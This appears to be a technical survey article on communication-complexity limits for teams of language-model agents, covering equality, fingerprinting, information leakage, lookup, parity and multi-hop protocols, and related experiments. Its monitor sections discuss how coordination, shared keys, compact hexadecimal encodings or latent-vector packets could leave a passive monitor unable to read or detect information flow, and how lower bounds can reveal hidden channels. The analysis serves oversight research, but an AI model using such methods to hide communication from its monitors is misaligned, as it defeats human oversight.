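# Formal limits on what teams of communicating AI agents can compute or hide

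## How theory counts what agents must tell each other

Communication complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many bits two or more parties must exchange to compute something when each holds only part of the input. Andrew Yao founded it in 1979 while studying computations that run on several machines at once. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, meaning language models that each work on a task with their own context. A team is a group of agents that hold different parts of the input or the work and exchange messages to combine them.

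*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents that must determine whether a customer received the right connector. One agent can see which type the customer ordered, and the other can see which type arrived. Suppose there are two types, and the ordered and delivered connectors are each equally likely to be either type, independently of each other. If each agent sends its honest estimate of the chance of a match, both send "50%" whatever they have seen, so neither learns anything from the other. If the first agent instead sends the type it saw, which takes one bit, the second can tell whether the connectors match.

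This raises the questions of what the agents must send each other to get the task done and what someone who reads their messages can find out. The second question concerns oversight, since reading the messages is the most obvious way to supervise a team. A monitor is a person or program that reads them to find unwanted behaviour. In the connector case, a monitor who reads the two estimates sees two truthful messages and learns nothing about the order. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, stems partly from the worry that oversight designed for single agents may not scale to large populations of them. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that coordination can be hard to detect from messages even when an overseer sees every one.

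### Yao's model

The basic model has two parties, conventionally called Alice and Bob. Alice holds x and Bob holds y, each a string of n bits. Both know the function f that they want to compute, but neither knows the other's string. They agree in advance on a protocol, a rule for who sends what and when. In Roughgarden's *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), the only constraint is that each message must depend solely on the sender's own input and the messages so far. The transcript is all the messages from one run.

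The communication complexity of f is the smallest number of bits that a protocol can use on its worst input while always giving the right answer. For a yes-or-no question, this is at most n + 1, because Alice can send her whole n-bit string and Bob can send back the answer. The interesting results are therefore lower bounds, which are proofs that every such protocol needs at least a given number of bits.

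The model assumes that the players cooperate fully and have unlimited computing power. In *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games*, Leach (2026) lets the rule for each message be any function. A protocol that needs little communication may therefore be useless in practice. But a lower bound is very strong, because it holds even for players who can compute anything.

Two parties can sometimes send far fewer bits if they take turns, so a lower bound has to cover every possible back-and-forth. In an example from Roughgarden, Alice and Bob both know a network of n points. Alice holds a set of points that are all linked to one another, Bob holds a set in which no two points are linked, and they want to know whether the sets share a point. If only Alice may send, she needs a number of bits proportional to n. If they take turns, about (log n)^2 bits are enough. Alice names one of her points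 that is linked to fewer than half of the network, if she has one. All her other points are linked to it, so the search shrinks to less than half the network. If she has none, Bob names one of his points that is linked to at least half of the network. None of his other points are linked to it, so the search again shrinks to at most half. If neither has such a point, the sets cannot overlap. Each such exchange takes a fixed number of rounds, where a round is one step in which every party may send messages and read those it received.

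A deterministic protocol always produces the same transcript from the same pair of inputs. In a randomised protocol, the players also flip coins and may give a wrong answer with some small probability on any input. The coins can be public, where both players see the same random bits without having to send them, or private, where each player sees only their own.

With more than two agents, it also matters who receives each message. A message posted on a shared board reaches everyone, but a private message reaches only its addressee, so the sender has to repeat it for each additional reader. A protocol that uses b bits on a board therefore needs at most (k − 1)b bits when k agents use private messages, which is at most nine times as many for ten agents. A monitor can read the whole transcript of a board in one place. If ten agents can all message each other privately, the monitor has to watch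 45 separate links, and if it misses some of them, it has only part of the transcript.

### Checking that two records match

Suppose two agents each keep a copy of an n-bit log and want to be certain that the copies are identical. This is called the equality problem. The trivial protocol sends the entire log. Can another protocol give the same certainty with fewer bits?

There are 2^n inputs on which the copies agree, one for each possible log x that Alice and Bob could both hold. A deterministic protocol that is always right and never uses more than c bits has at most 2^c different transcripts. So if c is smaller than n, there must be two different logs, x and x', for which the protocol produces the same transcript when both players hold x as when both hold x'.

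Now suppose Alice holds x and Bob holds x'. Alice's first message depends only on x, so it is the message she sent when both held x. Bob's reply depends only on x' and what he has received, so it is the reply he sent when both held x'. Those two runs had the same transcript, so every later message matches it too, and the mixed run ends with the same verdict, "equal". But the logs differ, so the verdict is wrong. A protocol that is always right must therefore have c at least as large as n.

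The 2^n matching pairs form a fooling set: they all have the same correct answer, and no two can share a transcript, because mixing them would produce an input with the opposite answer. Yao used the idea implicitly, and Lipton and Sedgewick defined it, according to *Communication Complexity* (2010). The answer "not equal" requires at least one more transcript. That makes at least 2^n + 1 transcripts, more than n bits can distinguish, so exactly n + 1 bits are needed, as Leach works out. Some works, such as *Tight Bounds for the Randomized and Quantum Communication Complexities of Equality* (2021), give the figure as n, which is correct if only one player has to learn the answer.

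The same argument settles the second question for this task. A transcript that ends in "equal" can belong to only one pair of logs, so an observer who knows the protocol can recover all n bits of the log from it. Two agents that use no randomness and allow no errors therefore reveal the whole log whenever their copies match. Roughgarden uses an outside observer to explain what a transcript reveals. Treating that observer as a monitor of AI agents is an inference, and it assumes that the monitor knows the protocol. That assumption can easily fail, because agents that write to each other in ordinary language need not follow any rule the monitor knows.

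### A fingerprint instead of the record

Certainty is what makes equality expensive. Yao already showed in 1979 that the cost collapses if the players accept a small chance of error.

Both players see the same random string r of n bits. Alice counts the 1s in her log at the positions where r has a 1, and sends Bob one bit indicating whether the count is odd or even. Bob computes the same bit for his log and compares the two. If the logs are identical, the bits always agree. If the logs differ at some position, then for any fixed values of r elsewhere, exactly one of the two possible values of r at that position makes the bits disagree. The test therefore misses a difference with probability exactly one half. With k independent random strings, Alice sends k bits and the chance of a miss falls to 2^(−k).

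To compare logs of a million bits (about 125 kilobytes) deterministically, agents must exchange 1,000,001 bits. With seven random strings, they exchange only seven bits and a verdict, with a 1 in 128 chance of missing a difference. Twenty strings reduce that chance to about one in a million, for logs of any length.

This count excludes the shared random strings. If the players have only private coins, Alice can read her log as a single number, pick a random prime p below 2^31, and send p along with the remainder when her number is divided by p. That takes 62 bits, and Bob's one-bit answer brings the total to 63. If the logs differ, Bob errs only if p divides the difference between the two numbers. That difference is smaller than 2^1,000,000, so at most a million primes can divide it. There are about 105 million primes below 2^31, so the chance of error is under 1%. For longer logs, the primes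 must grow roughly in proportion to n, so the number of digits needed to write them grows like log n.

Roughgarden notes that no protocol with private coins does better than order log n for equality. A theorem that Ilan Newman published in 1991 limits how much more communication private coins can require than public coins for any problem. The proof replaces the unlimited public coins with a fixed list of random strings, where the number of strings is proportional to n. A counting argument shows that some such list works for all 2^(2n) inputs. Alice and Bob agree on the list beforehand, then Alice picks an entry at random and sends its number, which takes about log n bits. *Amortized communication complexity of an equality predicate* (2012) states a version in which the conversion adds a probability δ of error and needs order log(1/δ) further bits.

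The error bound holds for any pair of logs fixed before the random strings are drawn, but it does not cover logs whose author has already seen those strings. Randomness also does not reduce communication this much for every problem. Deciding whether two sets share an element still takes a number of bits proportional to n.

### What a reader of the messages learns

Counting bits gives the length of a transcript. To say how much a transcript reveals, one needs a measure of information.

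Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x) is H(X) = Σ p(x) log2(1/p(x)). A connector that is equally likely to be of either type has one bit of entropy. If one type turns up 90% of the time, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because guessing the more common type is usually right.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. In the connector case, the answer (match or no match) has one bit of entropy. Its mutual information with the ordered type alone is zero, but with both types together it is one bit. A monitor who reads everything one agent sends, and nothing from the other, can therefore learn nothing about an answer that the two streams together would settle.

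The leakage of an agent is the mutual information between its private data and what it sends. For example, Roughgarden uses a protocol in which Alice and Bob check whether their two-bit records are equal. Alice sends her first bit. If Bob's first bit is different, he announces "not equal" and they stop. Otherwise he echoes the bit, Alice sends her second bit, and Bob announces whether the records are equal. Suppose all 16 pairs of records are equally likely. Half of the time the protocol stops early, and someone reading the messages learns both first bits but neither second bit. The other half of the time, the reader learns both records in full. Alice's record has two bits of entropy, and on average 1.5 of them leak. The reader learns an average of three of the four bits in the two records together, far more than the 0.81 bits of entropy in the answer.

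A k-bit message has at most k bits of entropy, so it can leak at most k bits. A short fingerprint therefore limits leakage as well as reducing communication. A reader who knows the random strings and sees the seven-bit fingerprint of a million-bit log learns at most seven bits of information about the log. Random bits that the agents know but the monitor does not are a separate case, called a shared key.

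The last tool is the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through the message M, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;M), so processing a message cannot add information about its source. Suppose one of four services has failed, each equally likely, and an agent knows which. It tells a coordinator only whether the fault is in the front end or the back end, with two services in each. This report carries one of the two bits needed to identify the failed service. If the coordinator expands it into ten pages of analysis for the monitor, those pages still contain at most one bit about which service failed, unless the coordinator has another source. A good summary can still make a fact much easier to find, but the inequality does not measure the effort saved.

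The inequality has different consequences for different kinds of monitor. A passive monitor reads messages but does not change them or question the agents. Whatever model it runs on the transcript, it cannot learn more about the agents' private data than the transcript contains. A monitor that rewrites messages before delivering them is part of the channel, so the inequality also limits the receiving agent, which can learn no more about the sender's data through that channel than the rewritten message contains. A monitor that sees the private data itself is not limited to what the transcript reveals, and it can check whether a message follows from the input. But if k agents hold n bits each, this monitor must receive kn bits, and avoiding that kind of traffic is often the reason for splitting the task.

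### Assumptions, open problems and ordinary tasks

Most limits on running time are less certain than the bounds above because they depend on unproved assumptions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that the field lacks the tools to prove strong limits without such assumptions, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would soon disprove them. One of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in October 2026. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain simple form, needs time 2^(cn) on n variables, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI published a faster algorithm with a machine-checked proof, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*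 (2026). Results that relied on the hypothesis, including a bound on the time it takes to find large cliques in a network, lost their support but may still be true.

The communication bounds hold however fast the agents compute. The proof for equality counts transcripts and lets Alice and Bob compute for as long as they like between messages, so a faster algorithm would not reduce how much they must communicate. A faster algorithm could, however, undermine claims that a monitor could not tell two kinds of transcript apart within a reasonable time, because those claims are about computing time and usually rest on assumptions from cryptography.

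The log-rank conjecture, which Lovász and Saks put forward in 1988, is an open problem in communication complexity. The function f can be written as a table with a row for each x and a column for each y. The rank of the table is the number of its rows that are linearly independent, and log2 of the rank is a lower bound on the communication complexity. For equality, the table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its rank is 2^n and the bound is again n bits. According to the conjecture, the communication complexity is never more than some fixed power of the logarithm of the rank. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), in Computational Complexity, reports that in one night in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, which did not include the log-rank conjecture.

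*The Odd Shift is not sofic in dimensions d ≥ 3* (2026), from November, still lists the log-rank conjecture as open, and no title in Fortnow's selection of OpenAI's results, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), mentions it. Only a detail changed in 2026. *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (2026) gives examples that need at least on the order of (log rank)^2 bits of communication, which removes some logarithmic factors from an earlier result. The best general upper bound, which *Parity Decision Trees of Depth O(4^d log‖f̂‖₁) for Boolean Functions* (2026) credits to Sudakov and Tomon, is on the order of the square root of the rank. For a table of rank 2^40, ignoring constants, the two bounds are 1,600 bits and about a million bits.

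For some functions, solving several separate instances together takes strictly less communication than solving them one by one. This refutes the strongest form of a related conjecture, which held that solving them together never saves communication. *Beyond the Library* (2026) contains a machine-checked version of the refutation. We can infer that when a team has a batch of jobs, adding up the lower bounds for the single jobs does not in general give a valid lower bound for the batch. The equality results depend on neither conjecture.

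A typical input can require far less communication than the worst one. Suppose Alice and Bob compare their logs one bit at a time and stop at the first difference. On two random logs, they stop after two positions on average, having sent about four bits, and they never make a mistake. The bound of n + 1 bits still holds because it applies to logs that agree or differ only near the end, which random logs almost never do. Proving a bound for typical inputs requires choosing a probability distribution over inputs, which is the hard part, and then showing that protocols that send few bits fail on it. Yao proved in 1983 that any such bound for deterministic protocols also applies to randomised protocols that must handle every input. Random logs are a poor guide to copies of a log, since real copies mostly agree, and deterministic protocols need many bits to confirm agreement.

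This limits what a monitor can conclude from a short transcript. If a team uses no randomness, is always right, and sends fewer bits than the lower bound on every possible input, then some information must have travelled by a route the monitor did not see. A single run below the bound is only weak evidence of such a route, because the agents may have had an easy input or guessed well. They may also have shared knowledge from the start. In the theory, Alice and Bob share only the protocol and perhaps some random bits, whereas two copies of a language model share all their training.

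Agents can also send much more than they must. Even the best possible protocol has to send at least as much as the lower bound, and two language models that compare logs by quoting paragraphs to each other may send far more.

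## Looking up, matching and chaining facts across a team

Two agents comparing their logs can avoid nearly all the communication if they accept a small chance of error. When one agent has to look something up in another's records, randomness saves much less, and who speaks first matters most. Theorists call this lookup problem INDEX. In Chu and Shen's version, one agent has a maintenance manual that lists whether the machine needs service for each of K error codes. The other agent knows which code the machine is showing and wants the entry for it.

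If the agent with the code speaks first, it sends the code's position in the manual, which takes log2 K bits (rounded up), and the manual holder replies with one bit. For a manual of 1,024 codes, the total is 11 bits.

Now suppose the manual holder can send only one message and must send it without knowing the code. There are 2^K possible manuals, so if the message has fewer than K bits, two different manuals must produce the same message. Those manuals differ on at least one code. When the machine shows that code, the other agent gives the same answer for both manuals, so it is wrong for one of them. A single message that always works therefore needs all K bits, which is 1,024 in the example.

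Allowing errors shortens the required message by only a constant factor, so its length stays proportional to K, as Roughgarden explains. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) reproduces a short proof from David Woodruff's lecture notes. In the proof, the manual's entries are independent fair coin flips, and the other agent gets any requested entry right with probability at least 2/3. Each entry has one bit of entropy before the message arrives and, by Fano's inequality, at most H(1/3), or 0.918 bits, afterwards. Here H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The message must carry at least 0.082 bits about each entry. Because the entries are independent, the total is at least K(1 − H(1/3)), which is 84 bits for K = 1,024. If the agent may be wrong only 1% of the time, the same formula gives 941 bits.

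The bound also applies to an agent that summarises its own notes. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agents that work for a long time replace their history with a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) proves that the shortest summary that can answer a given set of later questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest one-way message for the corresponding communication problem. An agent that has noted 1,024 independent yes-or-no facts and can't predict which it will need must therefore keep close to 1,024 bits to answer reliably.

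### Correct estimates that lose the answer

An agent that knows the question can still reply in a form that loses the answer, as with the two 50% estimates in the connector example. Chu and Shen work out how much such estimates lose in general.

The score for a prediction is its log loss, −log2 p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. A 50% prediction has a loss of one bit, and a confident wrong one has a much larger loss. The lowest possible average loss when predicting the answer Y from information Z is the conditional entropy H(Y|Z).

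Let S be what all the agents know, and U everything that they observe privately. Let P* be the list of probabilities that they report if each correctly computes the chance of Y from S and its own observations. The reporting loss is

Δ_P = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P*).

The last expression is the additional information about the answer that someone who has read all the reports could get from the private observations. For the connectors, H(Y | S, P*) is one bit and H(Y | S, U) is zero, so the reporting loss is one bit, which is all the information in the answer.

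Agents lose nothing by sharing only their estimates if their private observations are independent of one another given the answer and S. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as healthy. Three agents all see an inspection that is right 75% of the time, and each also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. If the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent computes odds of 3 × 7/3, or 7 to 1. Multiplying the three odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing twice by the inspection's odds of 3 to 1 leaves about 38 to 1, or 97%, which is what someone with all four readings would compute.

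Matching fails this condition because neither connector type is evidence of anything without the other. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example in which three agents each see one fair coin flip and the team must determine whether the number of heads is odd. Given any two flips, the probability that the number is odd is still 50%, so the team needs all three. An agent can therefore hold a fact the team needs without being able to tell from its own data that the fact matters.

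At the opposite extreme, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all agents see the same evidence, exchanging messages cannot add information about the answer. Messages can still help a model make better use of the evidence it has, as can a longer chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards its answer).

### Lookup and matching with language models

Chu and Shen tested these predictions mainly on two models that anyone can download, Qwen3.5-27B and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, with Gemma-4-E4B as a check on a different model family. They limited how many tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) agents could send each other, starting at 64 per case. Separately, each model could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning before a reply. When agents exchanged facts, they chose which ones to send and a program copied the values into messages such as "E017=1", so agents could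 omit facts but not alter them. Another copy of the model then read the messages and gave the answer.

For the matching task, orders and products had a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating, which makes 64 combinations. Chu and Shen used four of them for development and tested on the other 60. When the agents sent probabilities, which a formula then combined, all three models got 44 of 60 right. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves, all three got 60 of 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the errors came from the format. The score of 44 is no better than a team would get by always answering "no", which would score between 42 and 46 because only 18 of the 64 combinations are compatible.

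They tested the formula more closely on nine versions of a task in which two agents each see a noisy sensor reading and half of a code. The code is informative only when the agents combine the halves. The reporting loss ranged from zero to one bit across the versions. For the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty for sending probabilities instead of facts was within 0.03 bits of the formula in every version. The smaller model deviated more because it made mistakes both in its own estimates and in reading the full facts.

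Chu and Shen ran 100 cases of the lookup task, with manuals of 16 or 64 entries. With 64 tokens, asking first gave the right answer in all 100 for both Qwen models. Sending entries without knowing the code gave 74. Only seven entries fitted into the message, and they included the right one in 29 cases, so the reader had to guess in the rest. Its guesses were somewhat better than coin flips, probably because exactly half of the entries in every manual called for service, so the entries it saw gave a hint about the others. When both agents could see the code from the start, both methods scored 100, so the advantage of asking first came from the manual holder not knowing the code, as the theory predicts.

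The advantage of asking first vanished once the messages became more compact. A 64-entry manual takes 460 tokens when its entries are labelled, although it contains at most 64 bits. In hexadecimal, where one character stands for four entries, the whole manual and the code together take 28 to 33 tokens. The manual holder could then send everything at once, and the reader was right in all 50 sampled cases, the same result as with asking first. The lower bound of K bits still holds, but a token can carry several bits, so a limit of 64 tokens does not rule out sending a 64-bit table.

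With 1,024 entries, the complete hexadecimal table still fitted into 256 tokens. The larger Qwen model received all of it but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. With the same messages and a reasoning limit of 32,768 tokens instead of 4,096, it answered all 25 correctly. Asking first also gave 25 of 25, with only 28 delivered tokens. But it needed three model calls, and the models read and wrote about 42,600 tokens per case in total, compared with 5,100 for the table in the original run. Models can therefore do a lot of computation that does not appear in a short transcript.

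Some models also fail to follow the low-communication protocol. Gemma's agents left out the code in 32 of 50 lookups, mostly by sending an empty message. Asking first then gave 35 correct answers out of 50, slightly fewer than the 37 from sending entries blindly. The reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and its entry. The smaller Qwen model omitted the code only occasionally, but when it did, the reader usually gave a wrong answer with complete confidence.

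In INDEX, the agent that asks knows exactly what it needs, which real coordinators often do not. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds team tasks from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software code, and identifies for each task a set of facts that are all necessary and together sufficient to solve it. Across eight models, splitting these facts among a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one model. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in the source documents. On two collections of legal documents, raising GPT-5.5's message limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased its success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, but raising the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

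In the financial tasks, teams did better when agents spoke in turn than when a coordinator asked them questions. The difference was 17.8 points when each agent held one key fact, and 31.4 points when one agent held all but one of them. The coordinator's questions were too narrow, so an agent with several relevant facts reported only some of them. When Park and colleagues replaced the questions with an open invitation to contribute, the coordinator's disadvantage was no longer significantly larger when one agent held most of the facts. Asking questions reduces communication, but agents may never share relevant facts that the questions don't cover.

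### How the costs grow with the team

Chu and Shen's teams have two or three agents. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) examines how the resources a team needs change with more agents. In its model, w agents divide an input of length N into equal parts, and one of them, the manager, gives the final answer.

A graph represents each run, and each node is one agent at one step. When an agent writes a token of its chain of thought, an edge leads to its own next step. When it sends a token, an edge leads to another agent's next step, or to everyone's if it broadcasts. An agent can take in only one token per step. The graph's size, its number of nodes, measures the total work. Its depth, the length of its longest path, represents the time the team takes. The communication budget is the number of nodes that send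 something, so a broadcast counts once.

Yao's players can compute anything, but these agents are transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use a simplified transformer in which each attention head, the part that retrieves information from earlier text, reads exactly one position. This model can find a matching entry in one step, but to compute the parity of a string of N bits (whether it has an odd or even number of 1s), it has to write a chain of thought whose length is proportional to N.

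Two general results limit what a team can gain. The first, conservation of size, is that a single agent can do whatever a team does with the same total work, up to a constant factor, by simulating the members in turn and writing down before each token whose turn it is. A team can therefore reduce the time but not the total work, and w agents can at best divide the time by w. The second result is that a team cannot save time without communicating. If a constant number of messages is enough no matter how finely the team divides the input, one agent could already solve the task in a constant number of steps.

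This leaves three possible patterns, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues find a natural task for each.

| Task | Messages | Depth | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | constant | constant | order w |
| Parity and other state tracking | order w | about N/w + log w | order N |
| Questions with k hops | order k | order k | order wk |

Recall is the lookup problem with a query that every agent can see. Each agent searches its own part of the records in one step, and the one that finds the entry sends it to the manager. Adding agents lets the team search more records without taking longer or sending more messages. The number of messages stays constant only if agents that find nothing stay silent. In the experiments, every worker reported either a value or "NOT_FOUND", so the team needed one message per worker.

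### Parity for 1,024 bits and 32 agents

In state tracking, a team must work out the combined effect of a long sequence of operations, such as where the pieces end up after a list of chess moves. Parity is the simplest case. To compute it, every agent except the manager must send at least one message. If one of them stayed silent, flipping a bit in its part of the input would change the correct answer but nothing the manager sees.

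Suppose 32 agents have to find the parity of 1,024 bits. Each agent first computes the parity of its own 32 bits, which takes 32 steps. Then 16 agents each send their one-bit result to a neighbour, which combines it with its own. Eight of the 16 agents with combined results send theirs on in the next round, then four, two and one in the rounds after that. The team sends 31 messages in five rounds and finishes after about 37 steps, ignoring constant overheads. A single agent would need about 1,024 steps.

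If the agents sent their results straight to the manager, they would also need 31 messages, but the manager could take in only one per step, so the team would need about 63 steps. Adding more agents soon helps less. With 1,024 agents holding one bit each, the time falls from 37 steps to about 11, while messages rise from 31 to 1,023.

This assumes that no agent makes a mistake. Each error flips the result, so the final answer is wrong exactly when the number of errors is odd. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that if M calculations each go wrong independently with probability ε, the chance of a wrong answer is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^M)/2. The 32 agents make 63 calculations, 32 on parts of the input and 31 to combine results. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the team is wrong 6% of the time. With one in a hundred, it is wrong 36% of the time, not much better than guessing. As the number of calculations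 grows, the chance of a wrong answer approaches one half for any fixed error rate strictly between zero and one.

### Following a chain of facts

In a k-hop question, each answer determines what to ask next. "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" has two hops, because the team has to find George's friend before it can find that person's boss. The facts are spread across the agents, and every agent knows the question.

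In the protocol that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues analyse, the manager broadcasts the current question, the agent that holds the relevant fact replies, and the manager forms the next question from the reply. A question with k hops takes on the order of k messages and k steps. Adding agents does not shorten the chain, because nobody can look up George's friend's boss before knowing who the friend is. It increases the total work, since every agent searches its facts at every hop. With 500 facts in groups of 20, 25 agents each run 20 searches to answer a 20-hop question, for a total of 500 searches.

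The lower bound assumes the worst placement of the facts, in which one agent holds those for the odd hops and another holds those for the even hops. A known theorem about combining rearrangements of five objects then implies that the two agents must exchange on the order of k bits. One token can carry about log(N + k) bits, so the argument leaves open whether a cleverer protocol could reduce the depth by that factor. If one agent holds the whole chain, the others don't need to communicate.

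### One agent, or a vote, instead of a team

Conservation of size raises the question of why anyone would use a team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes the related argument, from the data-processing inequality, that an ideal reader of the full context predicts the answer at least as well as an ideal reader of messages that depend only on that context. In its experiments, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require chaining several facts when both could write the same number of thinking tokens.

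The inequality gives no guarantee for a real model that reads long texts badly. The larger Qwen model misread the 1,024-entry table even when it was given the whole table. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they hid one sentence in a long document. Agents that each read the whole document and voted did worse as the document grew, while agents that each read a part of it did not.

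Voting among agents that do not communicate is easy to set up, but computing parity this way can take an impractical number of agents. Suppose every agent reads all N bits, writes a chain of thought of order log N tokens, and gives one answer, and the most common answer wins. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that, on long inputs, such a vote needs at least 2^(aN^c) agents to always be right, for some positive constants a and c. A team that combines partial results in pairs needs only N agents for the same depth. The proof treats each voter, with its short chain of thought, as a logic circuit with few layers, and the vote as one majority gate on top. James Aspnes and others showed in 1991 that such a circuit must be enormous to compute parity. The constants depend on the model's architecture, so the theorem can't be used on its own to calculate how many agents 1,024 bits would require. It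 also applies only to votes that are always right, and a single agent can compute parity without a vote if it may write order N tokens.

On ordinary questions, where every agent sees all the evidence, voting often does better than discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed an earlier study of 14 combinations of models and benchmarks. On average, single answers were right 67.0% of the time, votes among five answers 74.7%, and debates among five agents 71.5%. Across nine such studies, 53 of 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer became ties or losses when the team was compared with a method that could also sample several answers. These results fit the theorem that messages between agents with identical evidence cannot add information, but they have little bearing on tasks where no agent has all the evidence.

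### Older and newer tests

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested their protocols on models from 2024, mainly Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fixed in advance who would send what to whom, so the agents only had to do the individual steps. On parity for strings of 16 to 512 bits, agents that combined results in a tree were consistently more accurate than eight agents voting or workers all reporting to one manager. The measured depth and communication roughly followed the predicted trade-off. On questions with 4 to 20 hops, the protocol with repeated questions generally beat voting, most clearly on the longer chains, although voting sometimes won at four hops. Splitting the work made little difference to recall from short lists and sometimes hurt it.

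The experiments left out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, because such models do not reliably follow a prescribed strategy and the service the experiments used hid much of that text. The results therefore show that the protocols can work on older models, but not how newer ones behave.

Newer tests cover some of the same problems. Chu and Shen's lookup task is a form of recall with a private query, and the Qwen3.5 models handled it well. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents work out for themselves how to cooperate. It tested DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B in teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 tasks, sorted by how much communication each needs. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three, solved 62% of the tasks where one agent can collect partial results, such as finding a maximum. It solved 35% of those where information has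 to pass along a line of neighbours, and 12% of those where any agent may need data from any other, such as sorting.

Its success rate over all tasks fell from 61% with two agents to 18% with 100. Part of that decline is unrelated to teamwork, because the total amount of data grew with the team. When GPT-OSS-120B had all the data, its success on the simplest group of tasks also fell, from 97% to 20%. Splitting the work lowered success further, with the corresponding teams falling from 82% to 10%.

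The agents often communicated in a sensible pattern. To find a maximum, for example, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent. But Liu and colleagues found that in 37% of the runs they examined for failures, an agent answered before hearing from enough others, and in 29% an agent had all the data it needed but miscalculated. In one run, 100 agents had to compute a checksum that amounts to several parities at once. They submitted 12 different answers, though 86 of them gave the same one. A team like this can therefore exchange enough messages to meet a lower bound and still get the answer wrong.

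### What a monitor can expect to see

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues do not apply their bounds to oversight, so the implications for a monitor are inferred from their results. How much a monitor has to read depends on both the task and the size of the team. For parity, the minimum number of messages grows in proportion to the number of agents. For a k-hop question on a shared board, on the order of k messages are enough regardless of team size. For recall, one message can be enough for a team of any size.

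The minimum communication needed for parity could help a monitor detect hidden communication. If a team reliably gets the parity right but the monitor sees no messages from an agent other than the manager, then either someone else also had that agent's data or the data travelled by a route the monitor does not see. The lower bounds on communication for parity and k-hop questions hold for agents of any ability, so better models would not weaken this inference. The bounds on depth and total work are less secure because they depend on the limits of transformers.

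Recall can't be checked this way, because 31 of 32 agents can stay silent in a correct protocol. Each silence also carries information, because it means the entry is not in that agent's part.

Even when a task needs a lot of communication, a monitor may not be able to understand the messages. In the k-hop protocol, the replies state each intermediate answer, so a monitor can follow the reasoning from one person to the next. In the parity protocol, the monitor can work out the parity of every sender's part from the 31 messages, but it learns no individual bit and cannot tell whether an agent counted correctly. A monitor can easily read Chu and Shen's labelled entries, but it cannot interpret the hexadecimal version of the same manual without knowing the order of the codes.

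The bounds are measured in bits, which need not be text. In *LatComm* (2026), one model compresses a document into a fixed-size packet of internal numerical values, and a second model reads the packet directly to answer questions. On long articles, this was three times as fast as passing the text. The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions and receiving models of about one billion parameters, and did not include teams of agents. If a team did communicate this way, a passive monitor that can only read text could record every packet the task requires without being able to interpret any of them.

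## Networks of agents that coordinate without a central manager

In the parity and k-hop protocols, any agent could send its result directly to the agent that needed it. Large teams may not have such links. If each agent can write only to a few neighbours and no manager connects them, a fact on one side of the network takes time to reach the other, however few bits it contains. The main constraint is then the number of rounds rather than the communication budget.

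Theorists study such networks with the LOCAL model. The network is a graph with one agent at each node and a link between any two agents that can message each other. In each round, every agent reads what its neighbours sent in the previous round, computes, and sends them new messages. The definition in *Superlogarithmic Gap Result for LCLs on Trees in Quantum-LOCAL* (2026) doesn't limit message length or computation, so only the number of rounds matters. Lower bounds in this model therefore also hold in more restricted models, as *Distributed Lower Bounds via Automatic Self-Reduction* (2026) points out. For example, they still hold when message length is limited.

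The distance between two agents is the smallest number of links between them, and the diameter D is the largest distance in the network. Information crosses one link per round, so an agent's decision after t rounds can depend only on agents within distance t. *A Communication Complexity Lower Bound for Nonuniformly Convex Consensus Optimization* (2026) notes that if all agents keep forwarding everything they know, each knows the whole network and all the inputs after D rounds. D rounds are therefore enough for any problem the agents could solve with all the facts in one place, though the number needed ranges from very few to almost D, depending on the problem.

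### Consensus and leader election

In the consensus problem, each agent starts with a 0 or a 1, and all must end with the same value. If they all started with the same value, they must keep it. Without that condition, they could always answer 0 and never communicate.

Suppose a protocol reaches consensus in t rounds. Every input starts at 0, and the inputs then switch to 1, one agent at a time. The team's answer is 0 at the beginning and 1 at the end, so at some point changing one agent's input changes every agent's answer. In t rounds, that change can affect only agents within t links. Every agent must therefore be within t links of that one agent, so the largest distance between any two agents, D, is at most 2t. This means t is at least D/2.

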